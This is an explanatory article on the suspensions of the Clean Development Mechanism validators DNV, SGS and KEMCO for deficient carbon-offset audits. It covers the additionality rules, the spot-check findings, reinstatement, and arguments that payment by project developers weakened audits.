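# Suspensions of Clean Development Mechanism validators for deficient carbon offset audits

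## How the Clean Development Mechanism used private auditors

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was a carbon offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. The CDM let those countries meet part of their limits by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, where the treaty set no limits and cuts usually cost less. A United Nations body, the CDM Executive Board (the Board), registered the projects and issued the credits. The Board relied on private firms to audit the projects, and the companies behind the projects chose and paid those firms. In November 2008 the Board suspended DNV, the busiest auditor, and in September 2009 it suspended SGS, another of the three largest. The suspensions have some relevance to AI, because some AI companies now hire and pay outside testers on similar terms.

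### What the credits were for

The credits went by the name of certified emission reductions (CERs). The scheme's founding rules, UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism* (2001), made each CER equal to one tonne of carbon dioxide, or to the amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. (The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent treaty.)

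Most buyers were European companies. The EU's emissions trading system required power stations and factories to hand in an allowance for every tonne they emitted, but accepted CERs instead up to a limit. Companies wanted CERs because they were cheaper. *State and Trends of the Carbon Market 2009*, a World Bank survey (Capoor and Ambrosi, 2009), reports an average price of €11.46 for CERs bought directly from projects in 2008, while European allowances peaked at €28.73 that year. European buyers took more than 80% of the year's combined volume from the CDM and a much smaller sister scheme. Among sellers, China had 84% of the market, India 4% and Brazil 3%.

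When a German power company hands in one CER, it emits one tonne more than its allowances cover, and a project in China has supposedly emitted one tonne less. If the Chinese cut happened, the atmosphere is no worse off. If it did not, the world emits a tonne more than the treaty intended, but the power company has still met its legal duty and the Chinese developer has still been paid. Someone who buys a tonne of steel will notice if half of it is missing, because they need the steel. A CER buyer has no use for the reduction itself, and so would not notice in the same way if it never happened.

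If a review of a suspended auditor's work showed that the Board had issued too many CERs, the auditor had to buy replacements and cancel them within 30 days. The rules did not require the buyer or the developer to give anything back.

Buyers did worry that a credit might never arrive. According to Capoor and Ambrosi, before the financial crisis hit in October 2008, projects still at the audit stage mostly sold their future CERs for €8 to €12, while registered projects got close to the full market price. The discount reflected the risk that the Board would refuse a project, not whether the emission cut was real. Some buyers also paid a premium, at times more than €1, for "green" credits from outside the industrial gas business, though Capoor and Ambrosi read this mainly as a bet on which credits governments would still accept after 2012.

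Project participants had little reason to complain about a lenient audit, because their income depended on approval. Green's *Delegation and Accountability in the Clean Development Mechanism* examined the Board's decisions on 752 projects up to mid-2007 and found that the Board had initiated every formal review.

### Additionality, with a worked example

An emission cut earned credits only if it would not have happened without them. This requirement, called additionality, was essential to the whole scheme. A company that would have built a dam anyway, because selling electricity is profitable, does not cut emissions any further by collecting credits for the dam. Nobody can measure what would have happened otherwise, so somebody has to judge it, largely from documents that the developer wrote.

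Developers often made their case with an investment analysis, a calculation meant to show that without credits the project would earn too little to attract an investor. The following figures are invented for illustration.

A hydro plant costs 100 to build and earns 12 a year from electricity for 20 years. Its rate of return is the interest rate *r* at which those twenty payments are worth exactly 100 today:

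100 = 12 × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−20) / *r*

This gives a return of about 10.3%. Suppose the benchmark, the minimum return that investors in the country want from a power plant, is 8%. The plant's return is above the benchmark, so investors would build it without help. It is therefore not additional and should get no credits.

Now the developer changes one line of the spreadsheet and assumes that the plant will sell 22% less electricity. Income drops to 9.36 a year and the return to about 6.9%. On paper, no sensible investor would invest in the plant without credits, but credits worth a little over 0.8 a year would raise the return back to 8%. The plant now looks like the kind of project the CDM existed to pay for, although the river and the turbines have not changed. A shortfall of about 15% would be enough to bring the return down to the benchmark.

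The auditor's job is to challenge that one input. The developer may have an honest reason for it, such as a local grid that cannot absorb all the power in the wet season. The auditor should ask for the contract with the grid company, the sales forecast that the developer showed its bank, and the records of neighbouring plants. If the evidence supports a shortfall of only 5%, the return is about 9.6% and the case for credits fails.

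Schneider and Mohr (2010), in *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, a study for the environmental group WWF, found this assumption in a number of Chinese hydro projects, whose analyses put the electricity reaching the grid 20 to 25% below what the plants generated. They give it as an example of the poorly justified inputs that led the Board to reject projects that auditors had passed.

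### From design document to credits

The developer of the hydro plant first writes a project design document, at its own expense. The document describes the plant, argues for its additionality and sets out a monitoring plan. It also uses a Board-approved method to set the baseline, which is the emissions expected if nobody builds the plant. The host government must confirm in writing that participation is voluntary and that the project helps the country's sustainable development, but it is not responsible for checking the tonnes of emissions reductions claimed.

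The next step is validation, an audit of whether the proposed project meets the CDM's rules. A firm accredited to do this, or validator, was officially called a "designated operational entity". Under the 2001 rules, the developer chooses the validator and signs a contract with it. The validator publishes the design document, takes public comments for 30 days, examines the evidence and decides whether to approve the project. If it rejects the project, it explains its reasons to the developer. If it approves the project, it sends its report to the Board as a request for registration, so the Board rules only on projects that a validator has approved.

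Accounts differ on who paid the validators. Schneider and Mohr write that project developers and operators hired and paid them, which fits the 2001 rules. Green writes that the purchaser of the credits paid, usually a government. Both may have happened, since a buyer could join a project as a participant. Capoor and Ambrosi also mention arrangements over the cost of the design document and validation that could lower the net price of Chinese credits. This suggests that buyers sometimes bore those costs and paid less for the credits. The developer and the buyer both wanted the project approved, so it matters less which of them paid.

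Registration, the Board's formal acceptance of a project, became final eight weeks after the request arrived unless a government involved in the project or at least three of the Board's ten members asked for a review. After a review, the Board could register the project, demand corrections or reject it. Fees and a share of the credits covered the Board's costs, so projects helped to fund their regulator as well as their auditors, though developers could choose only the auditors.

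Once the plant is running, the developer reads the meters, keeps the records and writes a monitoring report, again at its own cost. It then hires an accredited firm for verification, the audit of how many tonnes of emissions the registered project has cut. The verifier may visit the site, interview staff and test the measuring equipment. It subtracts the project's emissions from the baseline, adjusts for any emissions the project has caused elsewhere, and certifies the resulting reduction in writing.

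The developer of a hydro plant benefits from a low figure for electricity sales at validation, because it makes the plant look unprofitable, but from a high one at verification, because every unit of power sent to the grid displaces power from coal or gas and so earns credits. A suspicious reader could compare the two figures, but the verifier calculates the tonnes of emissions avoided by the method in the registered design document and has little occasion to reopen the investment analysis.

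The rules called for different firms to do validation and verification, so that no firm would check its own work, but the Board could grant exceptions. Exceptions were common, and Green found that the same firm had done both jobs in 27% of the cases that had led to credits by July 2007.

The verifier's certificate counted as a request to issue the credits. Issuance became final after 15 days, again unless a government involved or three Board members objected, which they could do at this stage only for fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the auditor. The Board then had the CERs created in its registry, and most went to the accounts of the project's participants. Monitoring, verification and issuance could repeat for ten years, or for seven years with two renewals. A single opinion about a single spreadsheet could therefore support up to 21 years of credits, although each renewal required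 a fresh look at the baseline.

According to Capoor and Ambrosi, a project in early 2009 took an average of 347 days to get from the start of public comment to a request for registration, and another 203 days to get registered.

### Accreditation and the Board's intended role

To become a validator, a firm applied to the Board and paid a non-refundable fee of $15,000, plus the costs of its own assessment. Applicants from developing countries paid half of the fee up front. According to Green, an assessment team read the firm's paperwork, visited its offices and watched its staff carry out real audits. The team reported to the Accreditation Panel, a group of experts that advised the Board. The Board decided whether to accredit the firm, and the treaty's member governments confirmed the appointment. Firms were accredited only for particular types of project, of which there were fifteen. Some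 applicants had waited three or four years for accreditation.

The standards required each firm to have enough competent staff for its workload, documented internal procedures, insurance, and proof that it had no conflict of interest with the developers whose projects it audited. Being paid by the developer apparently did not count as a conflict. The Board had to reassess each validator every three years and could order an unscheduled assessment, called a spot check, at any time. If a firm no longer met the standards, the Board could suspend it after a hearing, with immediate effect. Projects already registered through the firm kept their status unless significant deficiencies were found in its reports on them.

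With that screening in place, the Board was supposed to intervene only in exceptional cases. *Record of project and issuance reviews based on DOE non-compliance*, an early 2010 newsletter from the campaign group CDM Watch, describes this as the original plan, with validators carrying the main responsibility for making sure that projects met the rules. The design of the cycle is consistent with this account. Approval by default makes sense only if the audits are good enough that most files need no second look. The Board's members also served in a personal capacity and had to meet only three times a year, so the Board was poorly set up to check every file in detail.

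At first, the process worked roughly as planned. In Green's sample of 752 projects, 81% went through registration without any intervention, and only 52 had a formal review. Requests for review later became routine. CDM Watch counted 367 of them in 2009, compared with 660 requests for registration. The counts alone are not enough to tell whether audits had worsened or the Board had become stricter.

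### The size of the market and the firms that dominated it

The scheme grew faster than anyone's capacity to check it. UNFCCC (2007) reported 819 registered projects in October 2007, more than double the number a year earlier. According to Green, the Board had issued over 160 million CERs by July 2008. By the spring of 2009, the pipeline contained more than 4,500 projects in about 80 countries, and only a third of them were registered.

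A developer whose project failed validation lost access to a large market. Capoor and Ambrosi estimate that buyers contracted for 552 million CERs directly from projects in 2007, worth $7.4 billion, and for 389 million in 2008, worth $6.5 billion. Most of these contracts called for payment on delivery, so far less cash had changed hands. Traders then resold CERs among themselves, in a market that reached $26.3 billion in 2008.

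In April 2008 only eighteen firms were accredited as validators, and only eight of them could carry out verifications. The number of validators roughly doubled over the following year, but Capoor and Ambrosi warned that new firms would not immediately end the shortage of skilled staff. They also described an acute bottleneck at the validators that delayed Chinese deals in the second half of 2008.

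Three firms accounted for 84.7% of validations and 84% of verifications in Green's data, which run to early July 2007. DNV had validated 374 projects, or nearly half. The German firm TÜV SÜD had validated 174, and SGS had validated 92, about 12%.

Each firm's market share depends on what is counted. Green also groups the 296 verifications completed by July 2007 according to which firm had validated the project. On that count, DNV's share falls to 39% and SGS's rises to 27%, probably because more of SGS's projects had been running long enough to earn credits. On either count, developers had few experienced auditors to choose from, and the top three firms spent much of their time verifying projects that one of the others had validated.

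## What the spot checks at DNV and SGS found

The spot checks found that DNV and SGS often could not show that qualified people had carried out and reviewed their audits. The checks did not uncover fraud, and neither suspension cancelled any credits. For each firm, the Board published only a three-page annex on what had gone wrong and a few paragraphs on the terms of the suspension.

### Five findings at DNV

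The Board ordered the DNV check at a meeting in Santiago in October 2008. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Forty-Third Meeting Report* (2008), members looked at statistics on validators' performance since May, noted the available sanctions, which ranged from warning letters to withdrawing accreditation, and ordered spot checks on two validators. The report does not name the firms, which were DNV and the Japan Consulting Institute (JCI), although the Board agreed to publish such names in future. The report also gives no reason for the checks, though poor statistics may well have prompted them.

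An assessment team visited DNV's office in Oslo in early November. The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* sets out five non-conformities, each with two or three parts.

The first finding was that DNV assigned experts to audits by sector and had not worked out what knowledge each technical area within a sector required. The sectors for which the Board accredited firms were broad. The energy sector covered both renewable and fossil sources, so an engineer approved for it might know gas turbines well but never have assessed a dam.

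The second and third findings concerned DNV's internal audits and management reviews. DNV had not decided how often to carry out internal audits, had not followed its audit plan, and had not audited all the regional hubs that handled CDM work. It could not show that it had fixed the problems those audits had found. Most of the actions called for in its management reviews had no deadline and nobody responsible for them. DNV also had no evidence that managers had considered the issues behind the Board's requests for review. This seems worse than the missing deadlines, because a request for review was the Board's most direct way of telling a validator that something in its work looked wrong.

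For the fourth, the team reviewed the files of five projects. It found a lack of evidence that the sector expert named on the audit team had contributed to the validation. In three cases DNV could not produce a contract review, in which a firm confirms that it has the staff for a job before accepting it. In three cases it had no record of how it had chosen the audit team.

The fifth finding was about technical review, a second look at an audit before the firm approves it. DNV had not documented its grounds for approving audits. It had no evidence of any technical review for one validation, and the person who approved one verification was not qualified to do so.

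### DNV's hearing and suspension

DNV answered these findings at the Board's next meeting, in Poznań, Poland, from 26 to 28 November. It disputed parts of two of them. On expertise, it questioned whether the existing standards clearly required an analysis for each technical area. The Board replied that an appendix to its list of sectors did require one, and that the scheme's founding rules required validators to have access to the relevant technical knowledge.

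On the five project files, DNV said that its procedures did not require it to document contract reviews or the choice of teams. But the assessment team had found records of contract review for some projects and not for others. The Board concluded that the procedure was either unclear or not consistently followed. DNV's recorded answer also did not explain the more serious part of the finding, the missing evidence of the experts' work.

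DNV responded to the other findings mostly by proposing corrections. It promised a three-year plan for internal audits and said it would define what a technical review should cover. It had also sent the team some evidence after the visit, including its response to the internal audit of one hub. The Board decided that DNV had resolved none of the five findings. On 28 November it suspended DNV with immediate effect and gave it six months to correct the problems.

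JCI had a hearing at the same meeting and kept its accreditation. The CDM Executive Board's *Forty-Fourth Meeting Report* (2008) shows that JCI also had non-conformities, but told the Board it had already corrected them and gave "substantial and detailed evidence". The Board sent assessors to verify the corrections and let JCI keep working in the meantime. The report does not describe JCI's faults, which may have been milder than DNV's. Still, the Board said it spared JCI because of this evidence, while much of what DNV presented at its hearing was a list of planned actions.

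DNV's chief executive, Henrik Madsen, accepted that the firm had to improve in some areas but called the suspension "a strong reaction", according to Reuters' *UN Suspends Clean Energy Project Auditor*. Rajesh Kumar Sethi, who chaired the Board, told Reuters that a suspended firm could be back within a couple of months.

### Six findings at SGS

A request to the CDM Executive Board for permission to deviate from the approved rules triggered the spot check at SGS. Validators could make such requests when a project could not follow the rules exactly. The information in this one did not seem to match what the Board had already received about the same project in two requests for credits and a request to revise the monitoring plan. According to the Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions*, this raised concerns about the quality of SGS's verification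 work. The Board did not name the project, and it did not think the inconsistency had affected the number of credits already issued.

The spot check that *Carbon traders concerned over SGS UK suspension*, a trade press report, describes as a surprise inspection cannot have been a complete surprise. The CDM Executive Board's accreditation procedure required the Board to name any firm facing a spot check in its meeting report, and the assessors planned the check after reviewing documents from the firm. The firm also had to pay for the check.

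The team visited SGS's office in Camberley, in southern England, and recorded six non-conformities. SGS had a remedy for each by its hearing in September 2009.

| | What the team found | SGS's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SGS lacked evidence of an independent technical review for two requests to revise monitoring plans. Its internal review had also missed the inconsistencies between several documents on one project. | Revised the review procedure, created new forms and briefed staff |
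| 2 | Technical reviewers were not catching gaps in the draft reports that audit teams gave them. | Same as for 1 |
| 3 | SGS did not thoroughly carry out contract reviews or identify the staff that each job would need. | Made approval mandatory for any change to the staff already approved for a job |
| 4 | SGS had little or no evidence of how staff had gained the competence for the roles it had approved them for. It had not defined technical areas in some sectors. | Defined technical areas in every sector, required experts to have experience outside auditing, and planned to reassess all staff |
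| 5 | Internal audit reports on lead assessors did not show that SGS used the shortcomings it found to make improvements. | Assigned staff to follow up and revised the audit checklists |
| 6 | SGS sometimes failed to make effective use of its performance appraisals when judging whether assessors were competent. | Set objective criteria and a fixed frequency for evaluating all team members, including reviewers |

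The fourth finding was that SGS had approved staff for technical areas on "anecdotal evidences", mainly that they had taken part in earlier audits, although the accreditation standard required working experience. This was circular, because someone could become an approved expert on cement plants by going along on audits of cement plants, even if no one on those audits had ever worked in one.

The second finding is more serious than it looks in a table because it concerned the quality of the work. The reviews took place, but the reviewers missed errors. Most of the other findings at both firms were about procedures or missing records. The file does not give the number of reports involved or the errors they contained.

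SGS does not seem to have contested anything. It told the Board that it had made or was making the corrections and aimed to finish by the end of October. The Board noted that nobody had yet assessed the corrections, and on 11 September 2009 it suspended SGS until assessors had verified them on site. Ten months earlier, the Board had let JCI carry on working although nobody had verified its corrections either. JCI said that its corrections were complete, whereas SGS's were unfinished, but the two decisions are still hard to reconcile. Later in September 2009, the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-Fourth Progress Report* (2009) called for clear criteria on when to suspend a firm, on what terms, and when to lift the suspension.

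### Missing evidence and bad audits

Newspapers described the findings in stronger terms. Fortson and Warren (2009), in *Carbon-trading market hit by UN suspension of clean-energy auditor*, reported that SGS was "unable to prove its staff had properly vetted projects" or that they were qualified to do so. The claim about qualifications is close to the file. The claim about vetting goes further than the file, which cites missing evidence of technical review for only two requests, both for changes to monitoring plans. The trade press report on SGS went beyond the lack of proof and accused the firm of employing unqualified staff and not auditing projects sufficiently.

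*Offset disarray* (2008), a blog post quoting Nature News, reports that a DNV employee verified projects without proper qualifications. The Board's file, however, mentions an unqualified approver on one verification. An approver signs off on the audit team's work, so this finding does not show whether the team was qualified.

Neither file contains an allegation of fraud, the name of a project that should have failed, or an order to re-audit registered projects or replace any credits. The Board does not seem to have worked out how to apply the founding rule that required suspended validators to replace excess credits. At the December 2009 meeting where it reinstated SGS, the Board asked its staff to draft a procedure on validators' liability for excess credits.

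If a file has no trace of the sector expert's work, neither the Board nor DNV's own managers can know whether anybody competent checked the developer's figures. For the hydro developer that assumed 22% lower sales, the expert would be someone who knows hydropower and the local grid well enough to tell whether such a shortfall is plausible. An expert may have reviewed a project and telephoned the team leader with comments that nobody wrote down, in which case the audit was fine and only the file was deficient. This is a reasonable defence for one file, but it is less persuasive for a firm whose business was to ask developers for documents and to doubt whatever they could not document.

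The DNV sample is also too small to show how common the problem was. The team looked at five of the hundreds of projects DNV had validated and found three without a contract review. Even if the team picked the five at random, that result is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The SGS file does not include a sample size.

The spot checks are good evidence that DNV and SGS had poor internal controls, but weak evidence of how many of their audits reached the wrong conclusion.

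### What a suspended firm could still do

The suspensions were only partial. The Board let DNV keep handling requests for registration or credits that DNV had already submitted, which included answering questions, responding to reviews and sending documents the Board asked for. DNV could also continue validating and verifying under existing contracts.

DNV could not publish new design documents for public comment or upload new monitoring reports, which were early steps in the two kinds of audit. It also could not submit new requests for registration, for credits, for renewal of a project's crediting period, or for changes to a monitoring plan. The CDM Executive Board's *Forty-Ninth Meeting Report* (2009) records the same six bans on SGS, plus bans on requests to deviate from the rules and to change a project's design. The report does not explain the two additions, though the ban on deviation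 requests fits the case that prompted the spot check.

DNV's staff could still visit the site and go through the spreadsheets during the suspension, so a developer whose audit was half finished in December 2008 might have noticed very little. If the staff finished before the Board lifted the suspension, their report had to wait.

These terms protected clients, but they also let DNV and SGS continue their audits while they fixed the problem, even though the Board doubted whether they were putting the right people on those audits. The firms could submit work done during the suspension as soon as the suspension ended. Keeping deficient audits from being accepted therefore depended largely on whether the firms had really improved by then, and on the checks that followed.

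### Reinstatement

The Board reinstated DNV on 13 February 2009, after 77 days. Madsen said that the firm had taken the findings "very seriously" and had corrected them, according to Energy Risk's *DNV suspension lifted*. The Board attached two conditions, set out in its *Forty-Fifth Meeting Report* (2009). First, assessors would visit within three months to check that the corrections were in place and working. They would focus on a review of all DNV's CDM projects in response to the finding on expertise, and on evidence of internal audits at some sites. Second, the Accreditation Panel would judge from five randomly chosen DNV submissions whether the firm was still competent.

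The Board's published reports on the case do not include the results of the review of all DNV's projects, which might have shown whether the missing expertise had led to bad audits. The CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirtieth Progress Report* (2009) confirms that later in February the Panel chose the projects for monitoring. In September, seven months after the reinstatement, the Panel was still considering DNV's follow-up and planned to update the Board in confidence.

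SGS's suspension ended on 4 December 2009, after 84 days. In its *Fifty-First Meeting Report* (2009), the CDM Executive Board again required a visit within three months, with particular attention to the first and fourth findings, on technical review and staff competence. The Board closed the case in May 2010, according to its *Fifty-fourth meeting* report.

Both firms were reinstated in less than half of the six months they had been given. They may have worked hard, since every week of suspension delayed their clients' submissions. But many of the promised corrections were procedures, forms and criteria, which a firm can write quickly. It takes longer to find out whether reviewers have started catching more errors.

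### The five projects refused in February 2009

At the meeting where it reinstated DNV, the CDM Executive Board refused to register five projects, all of which DNV had validated. In *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*, a comment on River Resource Hub, the campaign group International Rivers scored this as "0 for 5" and wondered whether DNV's auditing would look better at the next meeting.

The Board did refuse the five projects, and its reasons concerned additionality and baselines, the core of a validator's job. Four were projects to generate power from waste heat at coking plants in Shanxi, China. Each used a benchmark return that the Board did not think reflected the project's risks, because the plants would sell the electricity to the grid rather than use it themselves. The fifth was a biomass heating project at a Tata Chemicals fertiliser plant in West Bengal. The developer and DNV had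 failed to justify the choice of baseline, including the energy prices behind it, and the energy content assumed for the coal and biomass.

But the score of 0 for 5 leaves out the projects that the Board approved. According to the same meeting report, the Board agreed to register 36 other DNV-validated projects, most of them on condition that DNV or the developer corrected the documents. DNV was the busiest validator and had many projects before the Board.

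A fairer comparison is with other validators' projects at the same stage. That week the Board took final decisions on 28 projects that had already gone through a formal review. It refused five of the 13 that DNV had validated and none of the 15 that other firms had validated. This looks bad for DNV, although four of the five refusals were for the same mistake about the same kind of plant, so they are closer to two errors than five. DNV had also submitted all five projects before its suspension, so the refusals cannot show whether its repairs had helped.

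### Clients and the supply of credits

*Climate change conference in Poznan* says the DNV suspension "shocked the carbon market". The suspension seems to have hurt mostly the scheme's reputation. In *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, Holliday expected further delays to credits but found the market robust.

DNV told Reuters that it had not lost any clients and that only a limited number of its projects were close to receiving credits. An adviser to Trading Emissions, a DNV client, said the company had a handful of projects in validation with DNV but had "diversified away from them". After the reinstatement, SWZ Maritime also reported that only a limited number of projects had been delayed. Much of this information comes from DNV, which had reason to play the problem down, but the numbers are broadly consistent with its account.

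Projects verified by DNV received over 900,000 credits in October 2008, according to Reuters. If that was a typical month, a complete stop for 77 days would have delayed a little over two million credits, less than 1% of the roughly 255 million the Board had issued by the day it reinstated DNV. The actual number was probably smaller, because requests already submitted were still processed. For projects still awaiting registration, eleven weeks was a modest addition to a wait of about a year and a half.

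A developer that had promised credits by a certain date could still miss it because of its auditor's failings. The CDM Accreditation Panel called some harm to clients' projects "inevitable" and considered ways to limit it. One was to require contracts to state who was liable if the Board suspended a validator, with insurance to cover that liability. Another was to have the Board hire a second validator to finish the suspended firm's work. The Panel wanted more study of both. In the meantime, it recommended narrower suspensions, covering particular sites or activities, and penalties short of suspension.

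Developers had more firms to choose from by the time of the SGS case. In December 2008, some sectors had three or fewer firms accredited to verify projects. The Board accredited more firms in 2009, and by September there were 27. The Panel concluded that even suspending one or two validators would no longer limit developers' choice for verification. Traders were still worried when the Board suspended SGS.

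The suspension also interrupted DNV's work outside the CDM. SWZ Maritime reported that DNV could resume auditing for two other programs once it was reinstated. These were Joint Implementation, the CDM's smaller sister scheme, and the Voluntary Carbon Standard, which certified offsets for buyers with no legal duty to cut emissions.

### KEMCO's partial suspension

In March 2010, the Board suspended TÜV SÜD and, at the same meeting, partially suspended the Korea Energy Management Corporation (KEMCO). According to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*, KEMCO had carried out 0.8% of all validations and had verified the emission cuts of only one project.

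Eco-Business reported that the decision followed a spot check, but the CDM Executive Board's *Korea Energy Management Corporation Modalities of the Suspension* traces it to a routine assessment after KEMCO applied to renew its accreditation. The Board turned down the application because KEMCO had still not built the Board's manual for validators into its own system, despite many opportunities, and because it allowed staff to qualify through energy auditing alone.

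The Board let KEMCO continue in three of the fifteen sectors, including energy industries and energy demand, and suspended it in the other twelve. Energy auditing is presumably better preparation for assessing a power plant than a landfill or a forest. The Board barred the same eight submissions as for SGS. KEMCO again had six months to make corrections, but this time the Board warned that it would withdraw the accreditation altogether if they were late or inadequate.

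Less than four months earlier, the Board had noted that KEMCO had passed a performance assessment, which judged a validator by its work on selected projects. The renewal assessment found deficiencies in how KEMCO qualified its staff. The Board lifted the partial suspension in July 2010, according to its *Fifty-fifth meeting* report.

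## The argument that payment by project developers weakened audits

Many critics of the CDM blamed the auditors' failings on their being paid by project developers, because a validator that wanted more work from developers had a reason to approve their projects. Lambert Schneider, who co-wrote the ratings of validators for WWF, described validators as "caught in an inherent conflict of interest" in River Resource Hub's *CDM Auditors Flunking Additionality*. He was already calling for sanctions and more independent auditors in March 2009, a month after the Board reinstated DNV, according to Global Issues' *A Development Mechanism That Cleans Little* (2009).

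### Lund's argument from delegation theory

The political scientist Emma Lund made the most developed case for this view in *Dysfunctional delegation* (2010). She used delegation theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) whose interests may differ from its own. In the CDM, the Board was the principal and the validators were its agents. Lund repeated this reasoning in her doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Governance in Practice* (2013).

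Lund begins with the advantages of delegating audits. Most validators were large certification and risk management firms with experience of similar work, and they could specialise by region and type of project. The Board would have had to build that expertise from nothing. But if it had checked everything the validators did, it might as well have done the audits itself. A principal that delegates therefore never knows for sure whether its agents are doing what it wants or what suits them. Delegation theorists use the word "slack" for the gap between what the principal wants and what the agents do.

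Leeway for validators would do little harm if they wanted roughly what the Board wanted, but Lund argues that the CDM's design gave them different interests. Developers chose and paid the validators, so a validator needed a good reputation among developers to win its next contract, and the easiest way to get one was to let projects through. The Board wanted strict audits, but it could only punish lax validators and had no contracts with which to reward strict ones.

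Nedergaard (2011), in *The political economy of the clean development mechanism (CDM) governance system*, points out that nobody could appeal against a validator's opinion, although the Board could review a project that a validator had approved. A developer that feared a refusal therefore had to use any influence it had before the validator signed its report.

In many similar arrangements, an agent's bad work harms somebody outside the contract, who then complains to the principal. Lund found no such party in the CDM, where nobody involved lost out if a project was not additional. Critics often compared validators to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the investment banks whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The CDM was arguably worse in this respect, because investors who lost money on overrated securities had a reason to complain.

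Environmental groups were the obvious candidates to fill the gap because they could comment on each project before registration. Lund doubts they could do this well, since they knew far less about a project than its developer and validator did, and in practice they rarely commented. CDM Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension (Newsletter #9)* (2010) describes how hard commenting could be. In April 2010 TÜV SÜD published the design document of a project called Plantar for comment, although the Board had just suspended the firm and barred it from doing so. CDM Watch found the document during a routine check a few days before the deadline, and groups in the host country still had to translate it. On the last day the comment page closed in the early evening instead of at midnight, so several groups could not submit the comments they had written.

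Lund also writes that competition for contracts pushed down validators' fees. She cites several studies reporting that validators responded by spending less time on each project, using more unqualified staff and taking on heavier workloads, until many could no longer read a developer's documents critically. This could explain the findings on staff competence in the DNV and SGS cases. A developer gains nothing from a more thorough audit, so it has no reason to pay extra for a hydropower expert. On this view, the payment arrangement could produce bad audits even at a firm where nobody gave in to pressure from a client.

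Lund accepted private auditors but wanted the Board to select and pay them. She also wanted new rules on additionality, because the existing ones left so much to interpretation that even a well-meaning validator would struggle to apply them consistently. Vague rules and payment by clients make each other worse, because when the rules allow several answers, a validator can pick the one its client prefers and still defend it.

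In *The Integrity of the Clean Development Mechanism*, a master's thesis in economics from the same university, Möller (2010) also concluded that the main problems arose because validators were driven by profit and so had different goals from the Board. But Möller and Lund reason from much the same theory, so their agreement adds little evidence that validators behaved as it predicts.

### Facilitators and a lawsuit

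Schneider said in DW's *The carbon trade* (2010) that auditors had been known to act like "a facilitator or mediator" when they should have been overseers. They had to bid against each other for projects, and an auditor that disappointed a developer risked losing future contracts.

Some facilitating was part of the job, since validators routinely asked developers to correct or clarify their documents before approving a project. An overseer would ask the hydro developer that assumed 22% lower electricity sales for evidence of the shortfall, and reject the project if there was none. A facilitator would ask for the same evidence, find it weak, and suggest what sort of letter from the grid company might satisfy the Board. The two validation reports could look much alike. Schneider did not say how common this was, but he knew the auditors' work well and had interviewed validators and Board members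 for the 2010 ratings.

Validators risked being sued as well as losing clients. The same DW article cited a Point Carbon News report that a developer was suing an auditor in a Chinese court after the auditor did not recommend its project under a carbon credit scheme other than the CDM. This was a single lawsuit, and DW did not report how it ended. Still, many of the same firms worked for several schemes, and most CDM credits came from China, so other validators had reason to take notice.

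### A small model of the validator's choice

The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose that a validator doubts whether a project is additional. If it cares only about money, it gains by approving the project when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *S*

Here *p* is the chance that a refusal would lose the client, *V* is the value of that client's future contracts, *q* is the chance that the Board catches the bad approval, and *S* is the cost of the resulting sanction to the validator. The fee for the current audit does not affect the comparison if the developer has to pay it whatever the verdict.

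In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a series of hydro plants, and its future contracts are worth €200,000 to the validator. The validator estimates a 30% chance of losing the client if it refuses a project, so refusing has an expected cost of €60,000. It puts the chance of the Board catching a bad approval at 5% and the cost of a sanction at €1 million, so approving has an expected cost of €50,000. The validator is therefore €10,000 better off on average if it approves the project.

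Each row of the table changes one of the four numbers and leaves the other three as they were.

| Change | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of approving | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €60,000 | €50,000 | Approve |
| Chance of losing the client falls from 30% to 20% | €40,000 | €50,000 | Refuse |
| Future contracts fall from €200,000 to €150,000 | €45,000 | €50,000 | Refuse |
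| Chance of the Board catching the approval rises from 5% to 8% | €60,000 | €80,000 | Refuse |
| Cost of the sanction rises from €1 million to €1.5 million | €60,000 | €75,000 | Refuse |

A validator is more likely to lose a client that can easily switch to another validator. The Board made it easier for a disappointed developer to switch when it accredited more validators in 2009. In the model, more competition among validators makes lenient audits more attractive to them.

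The value of future contracts varies widely between clients. A company that builds a single dam has little more work to offer, especially since the rules usually required a different firm to do the verification. If its future business is worth only €20,000, refusing costs the validator an expected €6,000, and the validator is better off refusing. The temptation is greatest with developers that have many projects. If the payment argument is right, validators should have been more lenient with repeat clients than with one-off ones, which would be a good way to test it.

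The Board controlled the other two terms, through how closely it checked validators' work and how hard it punished them.

The cost of a sanction depends more on the other terms than the table suggests, because most of that cost is lost business. If the whole market shrank to a tenth of its size, the hydro developer's future contracts would be worth €20,000, but a suspension would also cost the validator only about €100,000. Refusing would then cost €6,000 and approving €5,000, so the validator would still approve. DNV GL, formerly DNV, stopped auditing CDM projects in 2014 because of a similar collapse, in which the number of projects fell to less than a tenth of what it had been a year earlier. A validator that expects to leave the market soon has little reason to please its clients or to fear the Board.

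A threat of legal action adds to the cost of refusing. In the second row of the table, the validator refuses. If refusing also carries a 3% chance of a lawsuit that costs €500,000, its expected cost rises by €15,000 to €55,000, and the validator is again better off approving.

The model leaves out professional pride, which would lead many auditors to refuse a bad project even if they lost money. It also assumes that the validator knows the project is doubtful. A firm whose staff cannot tell a plausible sales forecast from an implausible one will approve bad projects no matter who pays it. Direct evidence for the payment argument would therefore have to show that a validator approved projects it doubted.

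### The suspension of TÜV SÜD

The Board reported evidence of this kind when it suspended TÜV SÜD on 26 March 2010. According to Eco-Business, the German firm was then the second-largest validator. It had validated 1,147 projects, nearly a fifth of the total, and verified 21% of all the tonnes validators had confirmed.

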